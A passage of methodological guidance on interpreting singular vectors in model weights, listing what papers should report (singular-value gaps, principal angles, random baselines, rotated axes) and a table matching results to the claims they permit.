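A paper that interprets a singular vector should report the singular values on either side of it and how it handled signs. A paper that compares models should also report both norms of E, the couplings within the cluster, the cuts, all the principal angles for both the left and right singular subspaces, and the random baselines. If it tests labels or interventions, it should report results for every rotated axis, not just the best one.

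*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report all of them instead of just one. For a cluster, that means reporting the input subspace, the output subspace and the map between them.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Couplings are much smaller than the gaps, and the measured angle is small | "This singular vector is stable under this change." |
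| The vectors mix, but the subspaces and the map between them stay the same | "The subspace survived, and the SVD returned different axes within it." |
| A subspace tilts much further than under matched random changes | "Training changed this subspace more than a random change of the same size would." |
| A subspace tilts about as far as under matched random changes | "The subspace moved, but the size of the update is enough to explain how far." |
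| Rotated axes earn similar labels and have similar effects | "The model uses this subspace for dates," if deleting the whole subspace has the predicted effect |
| One axis has a larger effect than nearly all rotated axes, including on new data | "Within this cluster, the intervention singles out this axis." |
| A direction matches one in another model after an alignment fitted to separate data, well above the random baseline | "A similar direction occurs in both models." |
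| The only evidence is a low cosine between singular vectors with a small gap | "The singular vectors differ." |
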